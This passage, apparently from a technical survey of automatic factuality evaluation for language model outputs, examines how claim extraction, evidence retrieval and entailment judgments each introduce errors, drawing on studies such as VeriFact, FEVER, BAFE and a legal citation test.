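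Extraction errors also depend on the type of text. Sentences about a mountain or an element mostly concern one named thing, so the extractor can make them clear on their own by inserting the name. Answers to users' questions contain more conditions, causes and comparisons that run across sentences. The TriQua experiments show this effect by running the same extractors on different texts. A judge model rated 99.5% of RefChecker's claims as faithful to the biographies, but only 92.9% as faithful to the LongFact responses, which cover more abstract subjects. For VeriScore, the rate fell from 99.6% to 97.0%. Language models rather than people made these judgments, and two judge models agreed only moderately on individual claims.

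The extractors also differed. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the VeriFact annotators examined SAFE's output. VeriFastScore is a small Llama model that Rajendhran and colleagues trained to extract and verify all the claims in a response at once, which makes it about six times faster than VeriScore. Working in a single pass may explain some of its omissions. In half of the affected responses, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences. This is worrying because a pipeline that skips the start of a biography misses the most accurate part. But only six of the 21 responses (29%) were affected, so this pattern was seen in about three.

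### Completing the claims with VeriFact

VeriFact adds a repair step between extraction and search. Three language models check each of SAFE's claims for missing conditions, unclear references and unfinished comparisons. If any of the three finds a problem, a model rewrites the claim with the missing context. The system also looks for words in the response that appear in none of the claims, and adds claims for any causes or time relations that SAFE missed.

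Each model alone agreed poorly with the human annotators (average chance-corrected agreement was 0.33), but together the three caught 89% of the claims that people had marked as incomplete. Liu and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because rewriting a complete claim should leave it correct.

The VeriFact paper tested its method on responses chosen because SAFE often failed on them. GPT-4o judged 56.7% of SAFE's claims incomplete, against 41.7% for the best other existing method and 22.5% for VeriFact. The number of missing relations per response fell from 1.22 to 0.76.

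SAFE's 56.7% is more than four times the 12.7% in the earlier check of the same extractor. The later check used deliberately harder responses and a language model instead of human annotators, so the higher figure doesn't describe ordinary use. GPT-4o was also one of the three models that VeriFact used to find problems, which could bias its judgments in VeriFact's favor. A version of VeriFact without GPT-4o still reached 26.3%, so any such bias probably accounts for little of the improvement.

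To see whether incomplete claims affect the final score, the researchers verified claims before and after people completed them by hand. Completing the claims changed the label of 24.9% of them. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted claims rose. The missing context had therefore mostly concealed errors, because vague claims are easier to support than precise ones.

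The effect on a typical score is probably small. On the ordinary prompts, 12.7% of claims were incomplete. If completing them also changed a quarter of their labels, about 3% of all labels would change. That could still matter when two models differ by only a few points.

### Different claims from the same text

Extraction can also produce different claims from the same response. Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

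This is less alarming than it sounds, because a single changed claim makes two lists differ. Most of the methods in the study produced around 27 claims per response. If the extractor reproduced each claim 97% of the time, independently of the others, only about 44% of lists of that length would match exactly. Many of the differences may also be harmless changes of wording.

Even a change of wording can affect a label, though, because VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query, and different words may retrieve different evidence. An added or missing claim also changes the denominator. Amatya and colleagues compared methods on the same prompts, which removes differences in difficulty, but they note that this doesn't remove the noise from extraction. Repeating the extraction on a fixed set of responses would show how much this noise alone changes a score.

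A pipeline needs a rule for scoring responses from which the extractor extracts no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave these responses a precision of zero. Under that rule, FAITH, the training method that shortened answers to almost nothing, had an average precision of 10% on general instructions. Excluding these responses raised the average to 78%.

### Measuring extraction on its own

An evaluator can measure extraction without searching for any evidence, because the original response is the only thing the claims need to match. There are three basic checks:

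- **Faithfulness** is the share of claims that follow from the response. A false claim that the subject model really made counts as faithful.
- **Self-containedness** is the share of claims that a reader can interpret without the response. A claim shouldn't lose marks for vagueness that was already in the response.
- **Coverage** is the share of the response's checkable statements that appear among the claims. Measuring it means reading the whole response, since a missing claim leaves nothing to inspect.

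*Distill and Align Decomposition* adds that each claim should be verifiable and of a size that suits the verifier. Verifiability needs a separate check because an opinion can be faithful and self-contained but still unverifiable. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of 300 VeriScore claims, both annotators judged that 24 were not claims.

For larger tests, an evaluator can compare the extractor's output with a reference list. *EAVer* pairs each extracted claim with at most one reference claim and calculates

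$$P_{\text{ext}} = \frac{|M|}{|\hat{C}|}, \qquad R_{\text{ext}} = \frac{|M|}{|C|}, \qquad F_1^{\text{ext}} = \frac{2P_{\text{ext}}R_{\text{ext}}}{P_{\text{ext}} + R_{\text{ext}}}$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the set of extracted claims, $C$ is the reference list and $M$ is the set of matched pairs. If the reference list for the *Salt Road* sentence has two claims and the extractor finds both but repeats one, precision is two thirds, recall is 1 and extraction F1 is 0.8. Omissions lower recall, while duplicates and inventions lower precision.

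The weak point is the matching, because EAVer accepts a pair of claims if their text similarity reaches 0.5, which measures shared wording rather than shared meaning. "Halvorsen was born in 1971" and "Halvorsen was born in 1973" differ by one character, so they would match even if the extractor had changed the year. "Per Dahl directed *The Salt Road*" and "*The Salt Road* is a film by Per Dahl" mean the same thing but score only 0.39 on a common measure of overlapping text.

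Stricter matching makes the second problem worse. Rajendhran and colleagues compared VeriFastScore's output with VeriScore's and found that 23.7% of claims agreed in both text and label under exact matching, but 71.6% did when a language model allowed for paraphrases. A model that judges meaning is therefore a better matcher, but it also makes mistakes, so its decisions need checking against human ones.

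Extraction F1 also depends on the source of the reference claims and how finely they split the text. In EAVer's tests, VeriScore scored 77.5% on VeriFastScore's data but 46.6% on FaStFact-Bench, which has human annotations. VeriFastScore's reference claims were generated by running VeriScore, so the higher score partly measures VeriScore's agreement with its own earlier output. GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt scored slightly higher on FaStFact-Bench (72.1%) than on VeriFastScore's data (69.1%), so VeriScore's lower score on FaStFact-Bench isn't simply due to harder data.

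A reference list must also be complete before it can measure coverage. In *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for checking the claims in scientific papers, software proposes candidate claims. Annotators then read the full paper, remove invalid entries, merge duplicates and add missing claims. They did this for 60 papers and found 7,300 claims, about 122 per paper. For another 240 papers, they listed only selected claims, about nine each, and *FactReview* doesn't use those papers to measure extraction recall. An extractor could find all nine selected claims and still miss most of the paper's claims.

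## Retrieval failures

A well-extracted claim cannot be checked reliably if the verifier never receives the relevant evidence. That evidence has to exist in the chosen source, match the search query, rank near the top of the results and fit into the short passages given to the verifier. If any of these conditions is not met, the verifier may be unable to distinguish a true claim from a false one.

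### Where evidence gets lost

Retrieval fails when the source doesn't contain the fact. No Wikipedia article mentions Halvorsen's bees, so no search of Wikipedia can find them. The source can also be too old. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, which can't be used to check anything that happened later.

Even when the source contains the evidence, the query can miss it. Queries often repeat the claim's words, but the evidence may use different ones. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that people wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences, gives the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes this claim without mentioning Fiji.

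The right page can also rank too low to be retrieved. FEVER's search compared the words of the claim with those of each page. Among claims that Wikipedia could settle, the top page held complete evidence for 25%, the top five pages for 55% and the top 100 for 87%. The system kept five pages and then picked the five sentences most similar to the claim, which cut the share with complete evidence from 55% to 44%. Extra searches can also lose evidence because the packet has a size limit and, as Pavlíček and colleagues point out, a new passage can push out one needed to check the claim.

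Search engines usually return only a line or two from each page, and this snippet may omit the relevant evidence. Zhao and colleagues cite the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays, which several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support. SAFE uses only snippets, and those it retrieved described him as an actor and theatre director, so it labelled the claim unsupported. Some snippets also included the note "Missing: career plays", which refers to the search terms, but a verifier could mistake it for evidence against the claim.

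To read more than a snippet, the program must download the page, and this often fails. In *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023) couldn't extract text from about a third of the pages in their search results because of paywalls, PDF files and blocks on automated downloading. Links also stop working. In *Give Me More Details*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that 58% of the links in a four-year-old dataset were dead.

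Search results change even faster. When Chen, Kim and colleagues repeated their queries two months later, only 30% of the URLs overlapped, but the accuracy of the final verdicts changed little. Liu and colleagues store complete web pages alongside their test prompts so that later evaluations can use the same evidence.

Finally, the evidence may be spread over several pages, as it is for 12% of FEVER's claims. One such claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. One page places the riots in Los Angeles County and another gives the county's population rank, but a search for the riots may find only the first. Evidence can also be scattered within a page. Pipelines split long pages into chunks before searching them, and *SEEK* (2026) notes that a chunk can be incomplete when the relevant details are in separate parts of the document.

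### Why missing evidence counts against a claim

With only two labels, a claim that the packet doesn't settle counts as unsupported. Song and colleagues also apply this to partial evidence. If the search results confirm that a singer released an album but don't give the year, VeriScore labels a claim that includes the year as unsupported.

A third label helps only if the verifier uses it correctly. Saeed and Razniewski instruct their verifier to answer "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim, and include three worked examples. They warn that without this rule, a verifier treats missing evidence as refutation and overcounts false claims.

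*GroundedGEO* (2026), a study of evidence in search rankings, shows how much missing evidence can lower an honest text's score. The researchers removed the records that proved the text's true claims but left its wording unchanged. With all the records gone, the honest text scored 0.447, close to the 0.427 of a fabricated one. Because the removal was deliberate, the result doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice.

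Retrieval fails most often on rare facts because few pages state them. For the FEVER claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert annotator added 34 sentences of evidence, so a search could miss most of them and still succeed. Suppose a third of pages are unreadable, roughly the rate that Chen, Kim and colleagues found. If the failures were independent, a pipeline would miss a third of the facts stated on only one page, but less than 4% of those stated on three.

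Recent facts have the same problem because few people have written about them yet. Chen, Kim and colleagues rated political claims on a six-point scale from true to false. When the search could return only pages older than the claim, accuracy on 200 test claims fell from 49% to 33.5%. Blocking fact-checking websites instead caused the same drop, so probably much of the loss came from excluding articles that had already checked the claim.

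Retrieval can fail to find support for minor facts because pages about the main subject tend to leave them out. A biography full of unusual details can therefore score lower than a bland one, even if both are entirely correct.

### When the wrong page confirms a claim

Bad retrieval can also cause false claims to pass. If a violinist also called Ines Halvorsen had won the Nordic Strings Prize in 2004, her page would appear to confirm the false claim about the cellist.

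*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows that a model may combine true facts about several people who share a name into one biography. FActScore can pass every claim even though the biography as a whole describes no real person. Chiang and Lee's modified score, D-FActScore, takes ambiguous names into account.

In the human audit by Amatya and colleagues, evidence about a different person with the same name counted neither for nor against a claim. A verifier could follow the same rule, but only if the packet contains enough detail to tell the two people apart, and a short snippet may give just a name and a prize.

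Snippets can mislead even when they come from the right page. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE rejected the correct claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. It had read a snippet that placed "75 wins & 50 nominations", the film's total for all awards, next to the words "Academy Awards". If the subject model had wrongly written "50 Academy Award nominations", the same snippet could have led SAFE to accept the claim.

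### FEVER's 961 wrong predictions

Thorne and colleagues made an early count of how often retrieval caused errors. They ran a pipeline that retrieved five pages, selected five sentences and used a small trained model to label the claim. They reviewed 961 of its wrong predictions by hand.

| What went wrong | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no correct evidence | 560 | 58.27% |
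| The search found valid evidence that the dataset's annotators had missed | 210 | 21.85% |
| The search found suitable evidence, but the model chose the wrong label | 133 | 13.84% |

Most of the rest involved unsuitable claims or annotation errors. Retrieval failures were about four times as common as entailment mistakes, but this ratio depends on how errors were counted. A prediction counted as wrong if either its label or its evidence was wrong, and 274 of the 961 wrong predictions had the right label. Those would not be errors in an atomic-fact pipeline that reports only labels. The 210 cases in the second row are gaps in the dataset rather than search failures.

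Better retrieval wouldn't have corrected all 560 cases in the first row. Even when Thorne and colleagues gave the same kind of model the right sentences, it labelled about 81% of claims correctly.

These results come from a word-matching search and a verifier from before large language models. Retrieval has improved since. In the 2026 experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, one search found complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, but it searched small collections built around that evidence, which is much easier than searching all of Wikipedia or the web.

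### Wikipedia instead of the web

The choice of evidence source can affect scores more than the differences between models. When Amatya and colleagues switched from web evidence to the subject's Wikipedia article, the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and its supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5. Models trained with FactGRPO and FLAME overtook it, but only FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

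Huang and Chen (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in a checker modelled on SAFE and found "very little impact on the evaluation outcome". Their counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. However, the two studies tested different things.

| | Amatya and colleagues | Huang and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text searched | The subject's own article | All of Wikipedia, in 33 million passages |
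| Search method | Keyword search over 25-word windows | Neural search with up to two queries written by a model |
| Texts checked | Biographies | Answers about specific objects, from 38 topics |
| Results compared | Precision and ranking | Correlation between claim counts |

The most likely explanation is the scope of the search. A search of all Wikipedia can find the page that names a film's director, which a search limited to one actor's article cannot reach.

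Another result from Amatya and colleagues supports this explanation. They compared Huang and Chen's released model with the model it was trained from, using F1@K at K = 100. The released model led by 2.7 points with web search and by 3.1 points with an index of all Wikipedia, so switching between the two sources barely affected the comparison. These prompts weren't biographies, though, so the type of text may also play a part. Checking the same biographies against all of Wikipedia would help separate the two explanations.

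Huang and Chen's correlations also don't show that scores stayed the same. If the Wikipedia search lost exactly half the supported claims in every response, the two counts would still correlate perfectly, but precision would halve. Response length can also raise the correlation, because longer answers tend to have more supported claims whichever source the checker uses. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, since a different source can change every score substantially and still preserve one comparison between models.

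### Searching again after a failed check

One way to reduce retrieval failures is to run a second search only for claims that fail the first check. BAFE, a checker built by Zhao and colleagues, first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, a language model rewrites the claim to stand alone and writes one Google query. The verifier then reads the titles and snippets of the top five results.

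BAFE agreed with the human majority on 89.3% of the 786 biographical claims that Zhao and colleagues used to test FActScore and SAFE. Its agreement rate was about 19 percentage points higher than FActScore's and five points higher than SAFE's. It cost about 7 cents per response, compared with 49 cents for SAFE.

SAFE did worse despite sending five queries per claim. Its searches often returned the same results, and in the *City of God* example they kept returning the misleading snippet. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a similar finding from FIRE, a system that decides after each search whether to search again. Small models repeated nearly identical queries, and forcing them to search more raised the cost without improving accuracy.

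BAFE's first check follows FActScore's method, so most of its 19-point advantage probably comes from flags that the second check overturned. The second check also repairs unclear claims, so not all of that gain comes from better retrieval. The test is also smaller than it looks, because the 786 claims came from only 18 responses.

BAFE's main weakness is that it never rechecks a claim that passes the first check. False claims that pass the Wikipedia check stay in the score, and the second check can only add more. If each check wrongly accepted 5% of false claims, and the two checks made independent mistakes, together they would accept almost 10%. Evaluators who use this method should recheck a sample of the claims that passed.

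### Snippets or whole pages

Reading whole pages should recover evidence that snippets leave out. Hu and colleagues tested this on 100 claims from XFact, a multilingual collection of claims that journalists had checked. Annotators judged that the snippets gave enough information for 46% of the claims and the full pages for 82%. When other annotators tried to work out the verdicts themselves, they were right 40% of the time with snippets and 71% with full pages.

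The annotators found that 78% of the full pages weren't directly related to the claim, so a verifier has to find a few useful sentences in a lot of irrelevant text.

Wang and colleagues found no benefit from longer evidence when GPT-4o-mini did the checking. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported sentences, was 55.3% with ten snippets, 53.9% with twenty and 51.1% with text from full pages. Guessing would give 50%. However, the program split the pages into chunks and gave the verifier only the five ranked highest, so the proof could still be lost if the ranking picked the wrong chunks. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, older model, and current ones may handle long evidence better.

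A more targeted search helped much more. When ElementCheck searched again for the parts of a sentence it had left unresolved, with ten snippets per search, balanced accuracy rose from 55.3% to 70.5%. The system caught 52% of unsupported sentences, up from 16%, but wrongly flagged 11% of supported sentences, up from 5%. Some of the improvement may come from checking each part separately rather than from the new evidence.

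### Three measures of retrieval

If a dataset records the evidence for each claim, an evaluator can measure the **recall of known evidence**:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{claims whose packet contains a complete set of recorded evidence}}{\text{claims with recorded evidence}}$$

Under this measure, finding one of the two pages needed for the claim about the Rodney King riots earns no credit. The measure is easy to automate, but it understates retrieval quality when the recorded evidence is incomplete, because a pipeline that finds a different but equally good source is counted as failing. FEVER's ordinary annotators found only 72% of the evidence that experts found with no suggested time limit.

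Measuring the **sufficiency of the packet** avoids this problem. A person reads the packet and decides whether it settles the claim, regardless of where the evidence came from. The reader has to consider all the passages together because, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes, scoring passages one at a time can't reveal a missing step in the proof. Ideally, the reader also doesn't know the correct verdict. The annotators who judged sufficiency for Hu and colleagues did know it, which may have made some packets seem more conclusive than they were.

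To estimate how many false flags retrieval causes, which neither measure counts directly, an evaluator can take a sample of flagged claims, search for evidence without restrictions and report the **share of flags overturned**. Min and colleagues did this for claims about little-known people and overturned three of 30 flags.

The Wikipedia test by Amatya and colleagues allows a similar rough estimate, using automatic web search instead of a person. The untrained model made about 28 claims per biography. The subject's Wikipedia article supported 5.5 of them, and the web supported 12.0, including nearly all of those that Wikipedia supported. Web search therefore overturned at least 6.5 of the roughly 22 claims flagged as unsupported by Wikipedia, or about three in ten. This rate may be higher than Min and colleagues' because human annotators had already rejected the claims in their study, whereas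 these claims had failed an automatic check against short passages.

When a flag is overturned, someone has to read the originally retrieved evidence to tell whether retrieval failed, because that evidence may already have contained the proof. But judging claims only by that evidence can hide retrieval failures. When Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, the annotators used the retrieved evidence alone, so a true claim counted as correctly flagged if its supporting evidence was never retrieved. The false flags they found were claims that had enough support in the search results.

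## Entailment mistakes

The verifier can misclassify a claim even when the evidence packet contains the right passages, as it did with the claims about Halvorsen's soundtrack and prize. Those two errors are clear, but many real cases are less so because they depend on how much a reader may infer from a text.

### What counts as support

In logic, a text entails a statement if the statement cannot be false when the text is true. Fact-checkers use a looser standard, in which evidence entails a claim if a careful reader of the evidence would accept it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, apply a similar standard to claims about court decisions. A claim passes if the decision gives enough evidence to conclude that the claim describes it accurately.

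Song and colleagues give a more detailed rule for VeriScore. They divide a claim into parts, such as an event, a place and a year, and compare each part with the search results. The table gives the rule for each verdict and separates two kinds of inconclusive claim among the 320 claims their annotators labelled.

| Verdict | Rule | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The results support every part | 176 |
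| Contradicted | The results contradict at least one part | 9 |
| Inconclusive | The results neither support nor contradict some part | 128 |
| Inconclusive | Some results support a part and others contradict it | 7 |

The rule doesn't specify how closely the evidence must match each part of a claim, and the connection between the parts can matter as much as the parts themselves. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence that he won and that he had this reputation doesn't show that the victory strengthened it.

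### Where readers have to judge

The invented examples below show six common sources of doubt.

| Source of doubt | Evidence | Claim | The verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The solo cello in *The Salt Road* is hers" | Halvorsen played on the soundtrack | Whether different words mean the same thing |
| Arithmetic | "She turned 50 in 2023" | Halvorsen was born in 1973 | Whether the verifier may calculate |
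| Background knowledge | "She was born in Bergen" | Halvorsen was born in Norway | Whether the verifier may use facts from outside the packet |
| Joined passages | One page names her as the film's cellist, another names Dahl as its director | Halvorsen played on a film by Dahl | Whether two passages can jointly prove a claim |
| Dates | A 2015 article says that she teaches in Bergen | Halvorsen teaches in Bergen | Whether an old article can support a claim about the present |
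| Hedged wording | "She may have written part of the score" | Halvorsen co-wrote the score | Whether a possibility can support a plain statement |

Most readers would accept the first two claims and reject the last. The other three depend more on the evaluator's rules.

Song and colleagues examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers and book continuations, half of which VeriScore had labelled as supported. The supported claims mostly resembled encyclopedia sentences, and the search results matched them in wording or meaning. One claimed that Indigenous women in Australia were not fully enfranchised "until much later". A search snippet gave the date as 1962, six decades after other women gained the vote, which most readers would accept as "much later".

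The rejected claims had no direct evidence against them. One was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, but no search result mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the period. Another was that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world, which a reader could only infer from many documents. Song and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell whether such claims are hallucinations, because snippets don't contain enough information.

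Models may also judge a claim using background knowledge that the source doesn't contain. Demir and Canbaz describe a claim that an appeal concerned a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The court's decision cited only a section number of New York's traffic law. The claim correctly explains what that section covers, and models often labelled it supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the explanation doesn't appear in the decision. An evaluator checking whether the claim is true would count the same verdict as correct.

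### Rejecting claims that the evidence supports

A verifier that accepts a claim only when the evidence explicitly states every detail will wrongly reject supported claims. Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they tested TriQua, their method of attaching qualifiers to claims, on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims with evidence. When the model Qwen3.5-122B checked each claim whole, it rejected 19% of the claims labelled supported and passed fewer than 4% of those labelled unsupported. When it checked the claims after TriQua had split them, it rejected 27% of the supported ones and passed about the same share of the unsupported ones as before.

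Here too, one rejected component is enough to reject the whole claim. To find out whether these extra rejections were mistakes, the researchers reviewed 50 claims that TriQua had rejected but that the dataset labelled supported and the whole-claim check had passed.

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed claim | 23 | The claim was badly worded, overstated the evidence, had the wrong scope or included an unsupported detail |
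| Verifier error or over-strictness | 20 | The evidence supported the claim if the reader allowed for reasonable paraphrase, inference or context |
| Decomposition error | 4 | Splitting changed the scope, lost context or attached a detail to the wrong part |
| Typo or inconsistent source | 2 | The claim or the evidence contained a mistake of its own |
| Not a factual claim | 1 | The text was an instruction |

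In the 23 flawed claims, TriQua flagged a real problem that the dataset's label did not reflect. Nearly half of its apparent false flags were therefore arguably correct, so the 27% rejection rate overstates its error rate. The 20 cases where TriQua was too strict are entailment mistakes.

With only 50 cases, the true share of over-strict rejections could be from about 28% to 54%. The review also left out claims that both methods rejected, where the verifier may have been too strict even without splitting. Liu and colleagues were judging their own system, and an independent reviewer might have sorted the cases differently between flawed claims and over-strict verdicts.

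### Accepting evidence that is only related

The opposite mistake is to treat evidence on the same topic as proof. Rajendhran and colleagues reviewed 401 claims that VeriFastScore had checked and estimated that about 8.5% of the labels were wrong. About 26 of these errors (76%) were false passes, and about eight were false flags. The false passes often occurred when the evidence matched only part of a claim, or described a similar person or thing at another time or place.

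VeriFastScore's design may encourage loose matching. It runs a search for each sentence of a response, then processes all the results together, about 186 snippets for a typical response. A date or place from a snippet about one claim can then seem to confirm a different claim. The loose matching occurred even though the model's instructions require the evidence to confirm "every detail" of a claim.

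These results are the opposite of those in Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore, where most errors were among the rejected claims. Rajendhran and colleagues sampled from data in which 59% of claims were labeled supported. If VeriFastScore passed a similar share of the 401 claims, about 11% of its passes and 5% of its flags were wrong.

The two audits used different verifiers and texts, so their results don't directly conflict. Amatya and colleagues' annotators didn't see the verdicts, while one author did the VeriFastScore review, using material that included the model's labels. Seeing a label can make a reviewer more likely to agree with it, so the 8.5% may be too low.

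### When the evidence settles nothing

A verifier can also pass a claim that the evidence in its packet doesn't settle. This is a failure to judge what the evidence entails, though not an entailment mistake in the narrow sense, because the verifier never had sufficient evidence.

Demir and Canbaz measured how often this happens in law. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses on what the court decided. The researchers had a language model write accurate notes on 85 decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals, and then create two kinds of faulty note. *Refuted* notes contradict the decision, for example by reversing its outcome. *Not-found* notes add something plausible that the decision doesn't contain, such as the length of a sentence or a precedent that the court never cited. Seven models then read each full decision with one note at a time, for 3,396 notes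 in all.

| Model | Refuted claims passed as supported | Not-found claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Average of all seven | 4.3% | 15.4% |

The models were much better at detecting contradictions than at detecting missing support. Llama 3.3, a weak model, accounts for a large part of the gap. Without it, the average for not-found claims falls to 9.9%, while the average for refuted claims stays at 4.3%. The gap almost disappears for Gemini 3 Flash, but that model may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to collect the real notes on which they modelled the synthetic ones.

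Invented precedents were the hardest to catch. On average, the models labelled 72% of them correctly, compared with 97% of claims that contradicted a condition set by the court.

This weakness matters more in an atomic-fact pipeline than in the legal test, which had twice as many refuted claims as not-found ones. VeriScore's data has 135 inconclusive claims and only nine contradicted ones. At the legal test's average error rates, a verifier would wrongly pass about 21 of the inconclusive claims and probably none of the contradicted ones. The legal claims were designed to mislead, so the rates for ordinary claims may be lower.

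### Two verifiers and 2,000 claims from Reddit

Two verifiers can give very different error rates for the same text. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied Reddit Answers, a search feature that answers questions by summarising comments from Reddit's discussion forums. They split its answers into atomic claims and checked 2,000 of them against three sets of comments:

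- those that the answer quoted
- those that it listed as sources but didn't quote
- the eight most similar comments that it had left out, taken from the discussions it had retrieved

A claim counted as unsupported if none of the three sets supported it. The two verifiers were MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model built to check claims against a text, and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge.

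| | GPT-4o-mini passes the claim | GPT-4o-mini flags the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **MiniCheck passes the claim** | 68.9% | 2.3% |
| **MiniCheck flags the claim** | 20.1% | 8.7% |

MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims and GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%. They gave the same verdict on 77.6%, but two verifiers flagging claims at random at these rates would agree on 66.5%, so chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.33. Goyal and colleagues found that it was 0.42 for the quoted comments and 0.09 for those the answer had left out.

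Nobody labelled the claims by hand, so the study can't show which verifier was more accurate. Goyal and colleagues treat the 8.7% that both flagged as a conservative sign of unsupported claims, but the true rate could be lower because both verifiers may fail on the same difficult cases. Reddit Answers often rewords comments heavily and combines several of them, which makes real support hard to recognise.

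Comparisons between topics may be more reliable than the rates themselves. In answers about finance, MiniCheck flagged 37.5% of claims and GPT-4o-mini flagged 13.5%, but both flagged a higher share there than in any other topic.

### Setting the strictness

An evaluator can choose how strict a check should be. With the two verifiers from the Reddit study, passing a claim if either verifier accepts it would flag 8.7% of claims, while requiring both to accept it would flag 31.1%.

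*FactReview*, the system for checking claims in scientific papers, has an explicit setting of this kind. It assigns each claim to one or more checks, which examine the related literature, the mathematical derivations, the code or the design of the experiments. A language model judges whether each check found sufficient support. A rule called a *gate* then determines how many checks must succeed before the claim can count as supported:

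- **Lenient:** at least one check
- **Moderate:** at least two thirds of the checks, rounded up
- **Strict:** every check

A claim with three applicable checks therefore needs one, two or three successes, depending on the gate. If only one check applies, the three gates are identical. At every gate, an unresolved contradiction or a scope mismatch blocks the claim.

The researchers compared the results with human labels for claims from 300 papers. *Coverage* is the share of supported claims that the system labels supported, and *false support* is the share of flawed or questionable claims that it labels supported.

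| Gate | Coverage | False support |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84.7% | 10.4% |
| Moderate | 77.6% | 6.8% |

The lenient gate passes more supported claims but also more faulty ones. Which gate makes fewer mistakes depends on how many claims are faulty. If the same rates applied to 1,000 claims, 950 of them correct, moving from the moderate to the lenient gate would remove about 67 false flags and add about two false passes. If only 500 were correct, it would remove about 36 false flags and add 18 false passes. A lenient gate is therefore more attractive when the subject model is accurate, unless a single false pass would be very harmful.

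Errors in applying the rules can also change these rates. In another test, the researchers kept the evidence, the sufficiency judgements and the moderate gate the same, but had a language model apply the final rules instead of a program. Coverage rose to 80.9% and false support to 12.4%. The lenient gate had higher coverage and less false support, so the language model was applying the rules less accurately, not just more leniently.

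These rates also include failures to extract a claim or find evidence for it, so they don't measure entailment alone.

### Measuring entailment mistakes

To measure entailment mistakes separately from other errors, an evaluator needs claims that are each paired with the exact packet the verifier read. People label each pair as supported or unsupported using only that packet, without seeing the verifier's verdict. The evaluator then calculates two error rates, the share of supported pairs that the verifier rejects and the share of unsupported pairs that it accepts. The second is EAVer's False Support Rate, measured against the packet. Neither rate counts retrieval failures, because the labels record whether the packet supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

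A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a verifier more often rejects supported claims or accepts unsupported ones. Goyal and colleagues report that MiniCheck's developers measured its balanced accuracy at 77.4%, so its two error rates average 22.6%. It might reject about 40% of supported claims and accept about 5% of unsupported ones, which would make subject models look worse than they are. If those rates were reversed, it would miss many of the models' errors.

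The direction also varies between tests.

| Verifier and test | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B on ClearFacts, whole claims | 19.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B on ClearFacts, claims split by TriQua | 26.6% | 3.5% |
| Seven models on legal claims, average | 2.2% | 8.0% |

The legal models rejected few supported claims, perhaps because a language model had written those claims directly from the decisions. On ClearFacts, some of the rejections were correct because the claims were flawed. Evaluators should therefore measure error rates on claims and evidence from their own pipeline rather than borrow them from a benchmark.

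The unsupported pairs should include enough contradicted claims and enough unsettled claims to measure the error rate on each separately. Because contradictions are rare, a random sample may contain too few. An evaluator can add more without distorting the error rate for each class, but overall accuracy will no longer reflect ordinary use.

Comparing verifiers with each other takes less work because nobody has to label the claims by hand. When Rajendhran and colleagues compared VeriFastScore with VeriScore on evidence from the same searches, the two gave different labels to about 18% of the claims that both extracted, yet their scores for whole responses had a correlation of 0.87.

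Disagreements between verifiers can help people choose which claims to read first, but a majority vote may not resolve them correctly. For 4.65% of the claims in the legal test, at least four of the seven models were wrong, so a majority vote would have been correct on roughly 95%. The best single model was correct on 97%.

Human annotators also disagree about entailment, which limits how well their labels can measure a verifier's accuracy. In VeriScore's study, three annotators read the same search results for 50 claims and labeled each claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. All three agreed on 41 claims, two agreed on seven, and all three differed on the other two. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.73, which is usually considered substantial. On average, any two annotators agreed on about 87% of the claims. A verifier that matches one person's labels 87% of the time therefore agrees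 with that person about as often as another annotator would. Small gains above that level may reflect a closer match to that person's habits more than better verification.

The annotators for *FactReview* had similar results on a harder task. Two people chose the same label out of four for 82.6% of 500 claims (chance-corrected agreement of 0.76), and a third resolved the rest.

A third opinion gives a disputed claim a final label but hides the disagreement. An evaluator can keep both the label and a record of the disagreement by reporting error rates with and without disputed claims. If a verifier makes most of its mistakes on claims that people also dispute, clearer rules on paraphrase or background knowledge may help more than a better model.

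## Tracing which stage failed

If a pipeline gets 30 of 100 labels wrong, its accuracy score doesn't show how many of those errors a better search would fix, because the verifier may already have had the evidence.

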